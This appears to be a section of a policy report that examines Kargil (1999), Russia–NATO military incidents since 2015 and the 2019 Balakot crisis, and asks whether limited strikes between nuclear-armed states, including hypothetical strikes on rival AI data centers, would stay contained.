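The order made the air attacks harder and more dangerous. Pilots had to approach through narrow corridors along the line, often from directions that gave them little time to see a target. They also could not see the line, since nothing marked it on the ground. Skardu, the Pakistani town that supplied the intruders, was 108 miles from Kargil and safe from attack. Lambeth argues that air attacks on the supply bases across the line could have spared the Indian army its bloody frontal assaults. He may be too optimistic, because most of India's aircraft bombed inaccurately and the air force used only two laser-guided bombs in the whole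 war. But the restriction certainly hurt the infantry, which had to attack uphill against men whose supply bases India would not strike.

Pakistan held back too. It did not reinforce the posts or attack the badly exposed Indian guns massed near the highway. Its F-16 fighters usually stayed 10 to 20 miles behind the line. Lambeth thinks India's restraint may have been the deciding factor in keeping them out, but in his magazine article he gives equal weight to India's advantage of 750 fighters to 350. Kaiser Tufail, then the Pakistani air force's director of operations, gave a political reason, which was that his pilots could hardly give air support to men whom their own army had disowned. Tufail's reason would not apply to an open attack by one state on another.

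### What India prepared in case the limit failed

During the fighting at Kargil, India also prepared for a larger war. Morris writes that its navy brought the eastern and western fleets together for exercises near Pakistan and positioned itself to blockade Karachi. An amphibious brigade moved to the west coast, and more than 58 battalions deployed to the border. India's air force held back some of its best aircraft in case the war spread. Pakistan responded by moving an infantry division to the border and mobilizing more troops.

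These preparations put pressure on Pakistan, but they also meant that a mistake could have had much larger consequences. Tipnis revealed in 2006 that he had authorized his pilots to chase Pakistani fighters across the line if the Pakistanis attacked first. Tufail recalled a few occasions when Indian and Pakistani fighters locked their radars onto each other, the last step before firing a missile, but no one fired. If a Pakistani pilot had, an Indian pilot could have crossed the line on the air chief's authority, despite the prime minister's order.

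### The evidence of Pakistani nuclear preparations

Bruce Riedel, who worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff, is the main witness for the claim that Pakistan began to ready its nuclear weapons during the Kargil war. His essay, *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House*, appears in a book on the war (Lavoy, 2010). The Mail & Guardian quotes him as recalling that on 3 July the White House received "disturbing evidence" of Pakistan preparing its arsenal for possible deployment. American officials also feared that India would tire of uphill attacks and open a second front, and that Pakistan would then use a nuclear weapon. In a later account, reported by NDTV, Riedel said that the CIA included the warning in its secret daily brief on 4 July and that the intelligence was "very compelling".

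In another American account, published in the Khaleej Times, Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew how far his military had gone in preparing nuclear missiles, and Sharif seemed surprised. If his surprise was real, Pakistan's generals had taken a step toward nuclear use without fully informing their prime minister, much as Lin Biao had acted without Mao in October 1969.

Pakistan denied making nuclear threats or readying any weapons. Some Pakistani newspapers claimed that the Americans had invented the danger to make Sharif withdraw. Riedel insists, in an account in Dawn, that the alarm was real, though he also says he advised Clinton to raise the matter when Sharif was away from his aides. The Americans clearly saw that the alarm could help them put pressure on Sharif. Morris adds that many sources mention Pakistan activating at least one missile base, and that there were reports of India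 readying its weapons too. One of his sources is *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, a 2001 RAND study by Ashley Tellis, Christine Fair and Jamison Jo Medby, who called it an early view that official documents might change.

Much of the press coverage goes back to Riedel, so the number of articles makes the case look stronger than it is. American officials probably believed the intelligence, but what Pakistan did is much less clear. Arzan Tarapore, a scholar of Indian military strategy, told ThePrint that probably neither country had an operational nuclear capability in 1999. His view is compatible with Riedel's account if the Americans saw Pakistan trying to make its weapons usable, but it makes the comparison several American officials have drawn with the Cuban missile crisis look doubtful.

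### Did nuclear weapons keep the war limited?

Scholars who credit deterrence argue that each government avoided a bigger war because such a war might have turned nuclear. Gerchicoff, who uses Kargil as a case study, finds this the most compelling explanation for the absence of full-scale war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that deterrence has "undoubtedly played a role" in the crises since the 1998 nuclear tests. The longer history also gives the argument some support. India and Pakistan fought three wars before the tests. In 1965, after Pakistan sent disguised fighters into Kashmir and then launched an armored attack, India invaded Pakistan and advanced toward Lahore. In 1999, India responded to a similar infiltration without crossing the Line of Control.

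Kapur thinks this view overstates the role of nuclear weapons in ending the war and understates their role in starting it. After losing the war of 1971, Pakistan stopped challenging India over Kashmir because another defeat could have been catastrophic. A nuclear arsenal protected it from that outcome, and a war between nuclear states would also draw foreign governments into the dispute. Jilani told Kapur that the weapons served both purposes at Kargil. Even Sumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty, who think nuclear weapons have stabilized the region, accept that Pakistan probably would not have tried the operation without them, an example of the stability–instability paradox.

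But the weapons did not make the operation inevitable. Benazir Bhutto, a former Pakistani prime minister, told Kapur that the army had shown her a similar plan in 1989 and 1996. She said she rejected it because Pakistan lacked the political and diplomatic means to turn a military success into a lasting gain.

Kapur interviewed the people responsible for India's restraint. General V. P. Malik, the Indian army chief, said the government kept its troops behind the line mainly to win international support. India could present itself as the victim as long as all the fighting was on its own territory. Malik conceded that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had ruled out a full-scale conventional war, but said they were "not decisive" in the order not to cross the line.

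Tarapore also argued, at an August 2022 seminar summarized in CSEP's *India’s Military Strategy in Kargil* (2022), that India held back because it was seeking foreign support, above all from the United States. India has since become less sensitive to foreign opinion, so he thinks Kargil "offers no assurances" about the next crisis. On this view the war was not a case of nuclear deterrence, because India's restraint depended on conditions that no longer hold. Malik's concession is a problem for the strongest version of this argument, because Pakistan's arsenal affected what India was willing to consider even if Pakistan had no operational weapon.

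### If the ground campaign had stalled

The explanations differ most clearly over what India would have done if its infantry had kept failing. If fear of nuclear war kept India behind the Line of Control, it should have stayed there even then, accepting more casualties or a bad settlement. Kapur expects that India would have crossed the line but avoided an all-out invasion. Tarapore's argument implies that India would have waited as long as its restraint was bringing American pressure on Pakistan, and would have had little reason to wait once that pressure failed.

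Kapur's interviews with Indian leaders support his argument. Malik told him that India would have crossed if the fighting had gone badly. Vajpayee said that "nothing was ruled out" and that he never thought Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, even if India did cross. The interviews took place between 2004 and 2006, and an Indian leader has reason not to admit that Pakistan deterred him. Kapur replies that they could just as conveniently have said they never considered crossing, and that they do admit they ruled out full-scale war.

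India's actions at the time mostly support them. Before Tololing fell, according to Morris, the army pressed for permission to cross the line and considered attacking in other sectors. Malik writes in his memoir that India came very close to widening the war in mid-June. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Kapur, that the army was confident of victory by early June. It also contradicts Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, who said the army never pushed to cross. Morris also reports that India threatened to attack across the line if other governments did not step in, as Tarapore's argument would predict. Some of this may have been bluff, like the Soviet threats of 1969.

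The same government faced a similar choice after militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001. It mobilized 500,000 troops and planned to seize territory in Pakistani Kashmir, so it would not always respect the Line of Control. Kapur thinks India never attacked mainly because Pakistan promised to restrain the militants, but he accepts that the risk of nuclear escalation played some part in 2002.

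Indian leaders were confident in their beliefs about Pakistan, but they could have been wrong. If Riedel is right, Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons while India was still fighting only on its own side of the Line of Control. Kapur himself warns that Pakistan could have seen rapid Indian gains as a threat to its survival, even if India didn't intend one.

India's restraint lasted through about three weeks of poor results, while the army asked for more freedom, and then the infantry began to win. From that point India could get everything it wanted by pushing the intruders off its own mountains, without attacking Pakistan. A government that lost its data centers to a missile strike could not recover them by fighting on its own territory. It could rebuild them, but any military response would have to take place outside its borders.

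## Military incidents between Russia and NATO states since 2015

Since 2015, Turkey has shot down a Russian bomber, a Russian fighter has knocked an American drone into the Black Sea, and American aircraft have killed Russians in Syria. Russia and NATO have not fought anything like the Kargil war. Russia and the United States own most of the world's nuclear weapons, and mutual assured destruction holds between them, but it did not hold between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 or between India and Pakistan in 1999.

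Of NATO's 32 members, only the United States, Britain and France own nuclear weapons. The rest rely on Article 5 of the alliance's treaty, which commits every member to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides what help to send. An incident between Russia and Turkey or Poland therefore involves only one nuclear-armed state, although the other is under nuclear protection. Russia can punish such an ally without attacking a nuclear power, and the ally has no nuclear weapons of its own to threaten Russia with in response.

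### Turkey shoots down a Russian bomber

Russia began bombing Syrian rebels at the end of September 2015 to support President Bashar al-Assad. Its aircraft soon strayed into Turkey, and in early October Turkish and Russian officials held five discussions about the violations and Turkey's rules for opening fire. On 24 November a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber at the border. Turkey told the UN Security Council that the intrusion had lasted about 17 seconds and reached 2.19 kilometers into its airspace, after ten warnings in five minutes. Russia replied that the plane had never left Syria and that nobody had warned the crew. The crew may have heard nothing, because Turkey broadcast the warnings on an international emergency frequency that the Su-24's radio could not receive without optional equipment.

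Both crewmen ejected. Syrian rebels shot the pilot, Oleg Peshkov, as he parachuted down, and killed a Russian marine on the rescue mission. President Vladimir Putin called the shootdown a "stab in the back". But the next day the two foreign ministers spoke by phone for an hour, and both governments said they would not go to war over it.

Russia retaliated mainly with economic measures. It banned charter flights and package holidays to Turkey, blocked some Turkish goods, restricted the hiring of Turkish workers and ended visa-free travel. It also sent long-range S-400 air defense missiles to its base in Syria, bombed Turkish-backed rebels, and cut off contact with the Turkish military. The dispute eased in June 2016, when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan sent Putin a letter of condolence.

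Of the incidents since 2015, Turkey's downing of a Russian bomber gives the most support to the view that a bounded strike could stay limited. Turkey deliberately destroyed a crewed warplane and admitted it, and Russia responded with sanctions. One likely reason is that Russia feared NATO. Another is that Russia could easily hurt Turkey's economy, since Turkish resorts depended on Russian tourists. The incident doesn't show which reason mattered more, and in either case Russia had lost only one bomber, which it could replace, in another country's war.

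In 2017 a Russian bomber hit a Turkish army position at al-Bab in Syria, killing three soldiers and injuring 11. Turkish officers called it an accident, and the Kremlin blamed coordinates that Turkey had supplied. The bombing killed more people than the Turkish missile had, but caused no comparable crisis. Relations had improved by then, which surely helped, but it also seems to have mattered a great deal that neither government thought the attack was intentional.

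### The battle near Khasham

The deadliest clash took place in eastern Syria on the night of 7 February 2018. About 40 American troops were near the town of Khasham with the Syrian Democratic Forces, a largely Kurdish and Arab force fighting the Islamic State. Russia backed the Syrian government's troops on the other side of the Euphrates. The American and Russian militaries had agreed on a dividing line along the river and kept a telephone line open to avoid fighting each other by accident.

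Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded American air forces in the region, gave his account six days later in CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018). His forces had watched fighters and equipment gather for a week and had reminded Russian officers over the telephone line that Americans were in the area. Between 300 and 500 fighters then advanced on the position while supporting tanks and artillery shelled it. The Americans called the Russians again before striking back. They attacked for more than three hours with B-52 bombers, gunships, helicopters, drones and artillery, and stopped when the fighters retreated. They reported about 100 enemy dead and lost nobody.

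The number of Russians among the dead is still disputed. Many reports said the attacking force included contractors from the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, but Harrigian declined to "speculate on the composition of this force". The Russian foreign ministry acknowledged that five Russian citizens might have died but said they were not soldiers. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators, estimated that 20 to 30 Russians had died, while Mike Pompeo, the outgoing CIA director, told the US Senate that "a couple hundred Russians were killed". Witnesses interviewed by the German magazine *Der Spiegel* said that no Russians took part in the attack and that the 10 to 20 who died had been posted nearby.

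Russia's ambassador to the United Nations called the strikes regrettable, and Russia did not openly retaliate. It had told the Americans that it had no troops there, so it could treat the dead as private citizens who had gone to Syria on their own initiative.

The telephone line helped, though less than American officers said it did. A week of warnings did not prevent the attack, but the calls probably kept regular Russian forces out of the fight, and they let the Americans open fire believing they would not hit any. The line worked better in March, when another force that included Russian contractors gathered near American positions and withdrew after the Americans telephoned. Defense Secretary James Mattis concluded from the withdrawal that the force was under Russian control.

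Harrigian also told reporters that the commander on the ground had decided to strike, under standing rules of self-defense. A battle that killed Russian citizens therefore began without a decision by either president. As with the Indian air chief's permission to chase Pakistani fighters in 1999, an officer far below the head of government had the authority to widen the conflict.

### Two encounters over the Black Sea

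On 29 September 2022 two Russian Su-27 fighters spent about 90 minutes near an unarmed British RC-135 surveillance aircraft in international airspace. Three weeks later Defence Secretary Ben Wallace told Parliament that one of the fighters had "released a missile in the vicinity" of the plane. AP (2022) reported that Wallace had suspended the flights and demanded an explanation from Russian defense minister Sergei Shoigu, who replied on 10 October. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted this. According to The Aviationist's *Russian Su-27 ‘Released Missile’ Near RAF Rivet Joint Aircraft Over Black Sea* (2022), the flights resumed with British Typhoon fighters as escorts.

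A year later the BBC reported, citing three Western defense officials, that the pilot had fired two missiles in the belief that he had permission, and that the first had simply missed (RNZ, 2023). They said he had misunderstood an ambiguous command from a ground station. South China Morning Post (2023) adds that another Russian airman tried to stop him. American military documents leaked in 2023 called the episode a "near-shoot down" and also mentioned a misunderstood radio message. The Aviationist's *Russian Pilot Deliberately Shot At RAF RC-135 Last Year* (2023) notes that the authenticity of the documents is in dispute. The officials and the documents may also rely on the same intercepted Russian communications, in which case they are not independent confirmation.

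If the BBC's sources are right, a Russian pilot tried to shoot down a crewed aircraft belonging to Britain, another nuclear-armed state, and failed only because he aimed badly or the missile was faulty. The British aircraft, an RC-135, is designed to intercept communications, so Britain had probably heard the Russian pilots talking. Its ministers still accepted an explanation that required no retaliation, which would have been very hard to do if the aircraft had been destroyed and its crew killed.

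On 14 March 2023, a Russian Su-27 approached an American MQ-9 surveillance drone from behind and began to release fuel, as a still from the Pentagon's video shows (Lawless, 2023, *Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British spy plane last fall*). American officials said a fighter then struck the drone's propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. Nobody died, and the United States kept flying drones in the region.

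The two defense ministers, Lloyd Austin and Shoigu, spoke the next day. The Department of Defense later disclosed that Austin did not speak to a Russian defense minister again until he called Shoigu's successor, Andrey Belousov, in 2024. The most senior military channel between the two countries therefore went unused for more than a year during the war in Ukraine.

### Drones, fighters and missiles over NATO territory

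NATO forces did not fire at Russian aircraft or drones during Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine until the night of 9–10 September 2025, three and a half years after it began. Russian drones crossed into Poland from just before midnight until 6:30 a.m., during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down. Lendon, Yee and colleagues (2025) report in *NATO shoots down Russian drones in Polish airspace* that Prime Minister Donald Tusk counted 19 intrusions and said nobody had been hurt.

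Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which allies meet to discuss a threat to one of them. Russia's defense ministry said it had planned no attacks on targets in Poland. Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, replied that one or two drones might stray but 19 could not. Investigators found no explosives in the Gerbera drones they recovered near Lublin. The lack of explosives is consistent with a deliberate test of Polish defenses, but Russia also uses cheap unarmed drones as decoys over Ukraine, and some could have gone off course.

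On 19 September three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew into Estonian airspace and stayed for more than 12 minutes. UNN's *Russia violates European skies with impunity*, which summarizes an article in The Economist, calls this Estonia's most serious such incident in over 20 years. NATO jets intercepted the fighters but did not shoot. Russia denied that they had entered Estonia.

Shooting down drones became fairly routine in 2026. On 29 May a Russian drone hit an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galati and injured two people. Romania had already recorded dozens of incursions that year, and on 24 July one of its F-16s destroyed a drone, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026). *Spanish F-18 shoots down suspected Russian drone over Romania* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) describes another interception on 16 August, the third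 in three weeks.

NATO also began shooting down stray Ukrainian drones. In May a Romanian jet destroyed one over Estonia, and the Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports that Ukraine apologized. Western officials had blamed earlier strays on Russian jamming. Russia repeated a threat to retaliate against the Baltic states if they let Ukraine launch drones from their territory.

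On 15 September Italian jets shot down a drone over Lithuania that had arrived from Belarus. Business Standard's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026) reports that the drone was carrying explosives and came down five kilometers from a hydroelectric power plant. Lithuania's defense minister said he could not yet tell whether it was Russian, and such doubt gives a government a reason to wait before responding.

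The incidents of November 2026 involved heavier weapons. On 20 November, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles fell in Poland during a large attack on Ukraine, hurting no one. Tusk called it a provocation, and NATO promised to send a radar surveillance plane. Four days later, a Russian reconnaissance drone crossed the border. Polish forces had permission to shoot it down but held their fire because it had turned back east and destroying it might have endangered civilians (Ion, 2026, *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO*). On 27 November, NATO jets took off again after an unidentified drone entered Latvia (UA.News, *Latvia sent drones into the sky due to an unidentified drone*). These intrusions, each lasting minutes or hours, have now continued for well over a year.

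These events give some support to the view that thresholds can move safely. NATO went from never shooting to shooting regularly, and Russia has not attacked the countries that fired. But the allies made this change gradually, and they fired only over their own territory and at uncrewed aircraft. They have been much more careful with crewed aircraft. Defence24's *Poland yesterday, Finland and Estonia today. More aircraft will enter NATO airspace* argues that the 2015 shootdown is a poor precedent for attacking Russian planes now, because Turkey had told Moscow beforehand what it would shoot at, while today's allies judge each intrusion separately. It also warns that Moscow may take this vagueness as permission to continue.

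### Sabotage without open force

European governments also accuse Russia of a long campaign of sabotage on their territory. WXXI News' *NATO jets shoot down a drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, officials in Germany, Denmark, Britain and Poland had recently blamed Moscow for acts including arson, surveillance of defense sites and drone incursions. Germany attributed an attempted drone attack on Leipzig airport to Russian intelligence. According to UNN, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organization, found that Russian sabotage of critical infrastructure in Europe rose 246 percent in 2023–2024. Ports and other logistics sites were common targets.

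The encounters over Syria and the Black Sea ended within hours, but sabotage has continued for years. The acts are usually too small or too hard to attribute to justify a military reply. European governments have mostly responded with accusations, arrests and tighter security.

This suggests that a state can take the lower steps of the MAIM escalation ladder, covertly damaging the infrastructure of countries under nuclear protection for years, without starting a war. The evidence that such sabotage works is weaker. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said in September that Russian strikes near the alliance's borders would only increase its support for Ukraine. He would be expected to say so, but European aid has continued. A saboteur who wanted to stop a rival's AI program would have to achieve much more than Russia has, and would probably need larger attacks that are harder to deny.

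### Acknowledged defense and denied attacks

The governments that admitted using force in these incidents said they were defending themselves. Turkey said it was protecting its airspace, the United States said it was protecting its troops at Khasham, and the allies that shot down drones said they were protecting their own territory. Moscow denied either the act or the intention when Russian forces fired at a British plane, hit an American drone or sent drones into Poland. No government openly said it had deliberately attacked another state's territory in any of these incidents.

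An attacker could not plausibly deny a bounded strike on data centers, because missiles hitting several AI sites on one night would not pass for a malfunction. Denial would also conflict with keeping the strike limited, since the attacker has to tell the victim what it has hit and what it will leave alone. It could do this by telephone, as the Americans did at Khasham. Russian officers could easily accept that message because their government said it had no troops in the area, but a government whose data centers had been hit could not claim to have nothing there.

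Low casualties probably made it easier for governments to let the drone incidents pass. But the downing of the Su-24 caused a seven-month rupture between Russia and Turkey although Turkish fire killed nobody, and the three Turkish deaths at al-Bab did little harm to relations. A night attack on a data center might kill hardly anyone, since few people work there, but a government that had lost its leading AI facilities would probably care more about the attacker's purpose, and about what it could no longer build, than about the number of dead.

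Of these incidents, the Leipzig plot came closest to an attack on a major facility. It failed, so Germany never had to decide how to respond to a successful attack.

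## The Balakot air strike of 2019 and Pakistan's reply

In February 2019 India bombed the territory of Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state, and announced it the same morning. No government did this in the incidents between Russia and NATO. Pakistan replied with air strikes a day later, and that night officials in several capitals feared that the two countries would start firing missiles. The crisis had subsided by the evening of 1 March. Both governments had tried to limit their attacks, but India's bombs had also apparently missed their targets, and analysts still disagree about how much of the outcome was luck.

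### From Pulwama to Balakot

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber attacked a convoy of Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-held Kashmir, and killed 40 of them. Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM), a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack, though the bomber was a local youth. Kurita (2023), in *The 2019 Pulwama Crisis and India-Pakistan Deterrence Stability in the New Era*, calls it the worst attack ever in the Indian state of Jammu and Kashmir. He doubts that Pakistan wanted an attack at that moment. An international watchdog on terrorist financing had put the country on its watch list in June 2018, and a move to the blacklist would have cut off much of its foreign money.

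India called home its high commissioner in Islamabad, Ajay Bisaria. He writes in *Pulwama* that Indian security experts told him a small operation had probably got out of control because the bomber happened on an unprotected target. Investigators concluded a year later that JeM had planned the attack meticulously but had not expected to kill so many people. If so, chance played a part even in starting the crisis.

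Prime Minister Narendra Modi faced a general election in about two months, and the army chief told Bisaria that India's retaliation would be much bigger than its last one. By Bisaria's account, twelve Mirage jets entered Pakistani airspace at about 3:30 a.m. on 26 February, stayed for four minutes and dropped five Israeli-made SPICE 2000 guided bombs on a JeM site near the town of Balakot. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, first reported the strike on Twitter before dawn. India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, confirmed it at 11:30 a.m.

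The location made this strike different from earlier ones. Balakot is in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province outside disputed Kashmir, and Kurita writes that India had not attacked a target in mainland Pakistan since the war of 1971. At Kargil, Indian aircraft had stayed on their own side of the Line of Control. In 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri, Indian special forces raided camps just across the line. Pakistan's army said those raids had never happened, so it had no need to avenge them. It could not deny the Balakot strike, because it had announced that strike itself.

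India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory for the first time in 48 years, and no war followed. This is better evidence than Zhenbao or Kargil that a bounded strike on a rival's homeland could stay limited.

### How each government marked its limits

Gokhale called the strike a "non-military preemptive action", meaning that India was fighting a militant group and not Pakistan's armed forces. He said in *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2019) that JeM had been preparing more suicide attacks and that India had chosen a camp on a forested hilltop, far from civilians. But he claimed that the bombs had killed "a very large number" of militants, including senior commanders. Although India limited its choice of target, it did not try to limit how many people it killed there.

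Pakistan rejected the distinction, denying that there was a camp at the site and treating the strike as an attack on its territory. Ghafoor said Pakistan would respond at a time of its choosing, and the government called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The air strike is the more likely reason for the meeting. The Carnegie Endowment places the meeting amid rumors that India would fire missiles, but Pakistan had announced it a day before those rumors began. The authority met on 27 February and, for the first time in its 19-year history, issued no statement afterwards. Ghafoor told reporters that it was "insane" even to talk about using nuclear weapons.

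Pakistan attacked at about 9:30 that morning. Its jets locked onto six targets across the Line of Control, including a military post, and then bombed open ground nearby, according to Ghafoor's account in Dawn's *2 Indian aircraft violating Pakistani airspace shot down; pilot captured* (2019). He said Pakistan wanted to show it could have hit the targets. In a statement published by ThePrint, the foreign ministry denied that this was retaliation and called it a demonstration of Pakistan's "right, will and capability for self defence".

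Indian officials, by contrast, said that Pakistan had tried to hit military sites in the attack and that Indian fighters had stopped it. Bisaria writes that five of 24 Pakistani aircraft flew about four kilometers past the line and dropped bombs near several military targets, including an ammunition dump. Ghafoor insisted that the aircraft had never left Pakistani airspace.

Ghafoor may well have been telling the truth about missing on purpose, but Indian commanders could not tell from the craters whether the bombs had missed deliberately or by accident. India continued to accuse Pakistan of escalating from a strike on militants to a strike on an army. Pakistan's attempt to show restraint depended on India believing its explanation, which India publicly refused to do.

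### The air battle, the pilot and the helicopter

Indian fighters took off to meet the Pakistani jets, and a missile hit a MiG-21 flown by Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. He ejected and landed about seven kilometers inside Pakistani-held Kashmir, where villagers beat him before soldiers detained him. Ghafoor announced that Pakistan had shot down two Indian aircraft and captured two pilots, then corrected the number of pilots to one.

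India claimed that Varthaman had shot down a Pakistani F-16 first. Pakistan replied that it had lost no aircraft and had not used F-16s. Independent evidence weighs against India's claim but does not settle which aircraft Pakistan flew. Kurita reports that analysts from other countries believe the MiG-21 was the only aircraft shot down in the dogfight. The International Crisis Group (2019) also found India's claim unconvincing because India had offered no evidence for it.

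During the same battle, an Indian air defense unit near Srinagar shot down one of India's own Mi-17 helicopters with a missile, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. This killed more Indians than the Pakistani air strikes did. India's air force admitted the mistake that October, after the election. Had Indian leaders or the public blamed Pakistan for the deaths that morning, Modi would have faced much more pressure to strike again.

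### What satellite images showed at Balakot

India's air force first suggested that its strike had caused up to 200 casualties, according to The Week (2019). Ghafoor said that the Indian pilots had dropped their bombs as they fled, in an open area where there was nobody to hurt. The satellite evidence supports his account of the damage, but not necessarily his explanation for it.

European Space Imaging's *PAKISTAN* (2019) includes a high-resolution image from the day after the strike that shows JeM's religious school standing with no visible damage. DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* compares images from before and after the strike and finds craters only in the woods, about 100 meters from the nearest building. According to The Citizen's *Jane’s Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military*, analysts at Jane's also concluded that no bomb had hit the buildings,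 but they did not think the site was abandoned. An image from August 2018 showed 40 people lined up there, and the analysts expected that most of the occupants would have been asleep indoors when the strike came.

Defenders of the Indian account say that ordinary satellite pictures are the wrong way to assess the damage. Newslaundry's *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (2019) reports that the air force gave the government twelve radar images of the camp and said they showed holes in the roofs. On this account, India used a version of the bomb that pierces a roof and explodes inside, killing the occupants but leaving the walls standing. But Nathan Ruser and his co-authors argue in The Strategist's *India's strike on Balakot* that even a bomb with a reduced charge would have caused damage visible from above. Jeffrey Lewis and Dave Schmerler, who analyze satellite images at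 an American nonproliferation center, told reporters much the same about the bombs India was said to have used, according to The Express Tribune.

Ruser and his co-authors also offer an explanation for the miss. They located three craters, all at similar distances from the likely targets and in almost the same direction, which suggests a shared error. A SPICE 2000 can steer by GPS toward a point defined by latitude, longitude and height. Because it glides down at an angle, it will land in the wrong place if the height is wrong. Near Balakot, the height GPS uses differs by about 33 meters from height above sea level. If someone entered one kind of height where the bomb needed the other, each bomb would have flown precisely to a point above the roof and continued into the valley. They acknowledge that another mistake in the data could have had the same effect.

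India most likely tried to hit occupied buildings and failed. A deliberate miss might look similar in satellite images, but India claimed to have killed many militants, and nothing in Bisaria's account suggests that anyone in Delhi wanted to spare them.

### The missile threats of 27–28 February

By the evening of 27 February, Indians were watching videos of Varthaman bloodied and blindfolded. Ajit Doval, Modi's national security adviser, spoke over a secure line to Asim Munir, the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI. An Indian official told Reuters that Doval had said India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat in Islamabad separately confirmed to Reuters that India had threatened to fire six missiles at Pakistan. The minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three for every Indian one. None of Reuters' sources suggested that the missiles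 would carry nuclear warheads.

A foreign diplomat later told Bisaria that at 5:45 p.m. Pakistan's foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua, interrupted a meeting with the American, British and French ambassadors to read out a message from the army. In it, the army warned that India had pointed nine missiles at Pakistan and could launch them that day. Around midnight, Pakistan's high commissioner to India called Bisaria to say that Prime Minister Imran Khan wanted to speak to Modi. Bisaria checked and replied that Modi was not available at that hour.

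Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote in his 2023 memoir that his Indian counterpart had him woken in Hanoi, where he was attending a summit with North Korea. According to The Wire, this was the foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj. Pompeo writes that she believed Pakistan had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons for a strike, and that India was considering an escalation of its own. He then called Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Bajwa, who denied it and said he thought India was preparing nuclear weapons. By Pompeo's account, American diplomats took a few hours to persuade each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war.

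Bisaria thinks Pompeo exaggerated both the danger and his own part in ending it. In a commentary, CISS, a Pakistani think tank, blames Indian diplomats for misinforming the Americans. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) examine five crises since 2001, including this one, and find no public evidence that Pakistan took any of the steps needed to ready its nuclear weapons for use. They think most of what others call nuclear signalling in these crises was noise, meant largely to get Washington's attention.

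All of these witnesses have something to defend. Pompeo was describing his own diplomacy, Bisaria worked for a government that dislikes outside mediation, and Moeed Yusuf later became Pakistan's national security adviser. During the crisis, Yusuf called it the closest the world had come to "a real nuclear crisis" since Cuba in 1962. His later finding does not contradict Pompeo's main claim, which is that each side *feared* the other was preparing and that both were wrong. Pakistan's fears had at least some basis. Deccan Herald's *Three years ago we were on the brink of war* notes that India's government later disclosed that its navy, including nuclear submarines, had been on operational deployment.

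It is harder to say whether India would have fired its conventional missiles. An Indian official told Reuters that he knew of no such threat, but Modi told an election rally that there would have been a "qatal ki raat", a night of bloodshed, if Pakistan had not promised to return the pilot. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, leaves open whether it was all a bluff. Pakistan also had reason to play up the danger, since alarmed foreign governments would put pressure on India. In April it warned Western diplomats of another imminent Indian attack, which never came. Still, Khan told parliament on 28 February that his army had been ready the night before to answer a missile strike, and the diplomats who dealt with Pakistani officials found them badly frightened. Pakistan's leaders probably believed the threat, whatever Modi intended.

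A missile exchange would have been much harder to control than the air strikes. Lewis calculates that a Pakistani missile could reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and a new Indian one could reach Islamabad in under six, so either prime minister would probably get no warning before a missile landed. The Stimson Center, an American research organization, adds that Pakistan could easily have mistaken conventional missiles for a nuclear strike or an attempt to disarm it.

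After urgent calls from American, British and Gulf officials, Pakistan decided to give the pilot back. Bisaria watched Khan finish his speech to parliament on 28 February and sit down without mentioning Varthaman. Khan got up again to announce the release after the foreign minister prompted him. Pakistan handed Varthaman over at the Wagah border crossing at about 9 p.m. on 1 March.

### Control and luck

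There is a good case that the two governments deliberately limited the fighting. India avoided striking Pakistan's army, and Pakistan says it avoided striking India's. India reopened its airspace within hours of the air battle, and neither air force attacked again. The two armies kept up their weekly telephone call. Kurita concludes that both sides were inclined to avoid escalation and that the crisis was less dangerous than is commonly believed, although he expects each such crisis to make the next one worse.

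Joshua White, a former White House official, was more pessimistic. He told Reuters that Indian and Pakistani leaders have long believed they can read each other's signals and de-escalate whenever they choose, yet weeks later outsiders still could not establish what each had intended. *The Balakot Crisis Revisited*, a Chinese perspective published by South Asian Voices, credits "a rare moment of luck" more than diplomacy between the two countries. Lewis compares Modi and Khan to the American officials of 1962, who learned only decades later that Soviet nuclear weapons were already in Cuba.

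Control explains why each government chose a limited attack and why Pakistan let the pilot go, but not why so few people died. India dropped its bombs at night on a site where, Bisaria writes, more than 300 militants were sleeping. If that number is even roughly right and the height error is real, the bombs left craters instead of killing hundreds of people because a height in the targeting file was wrong by about 33 meters.

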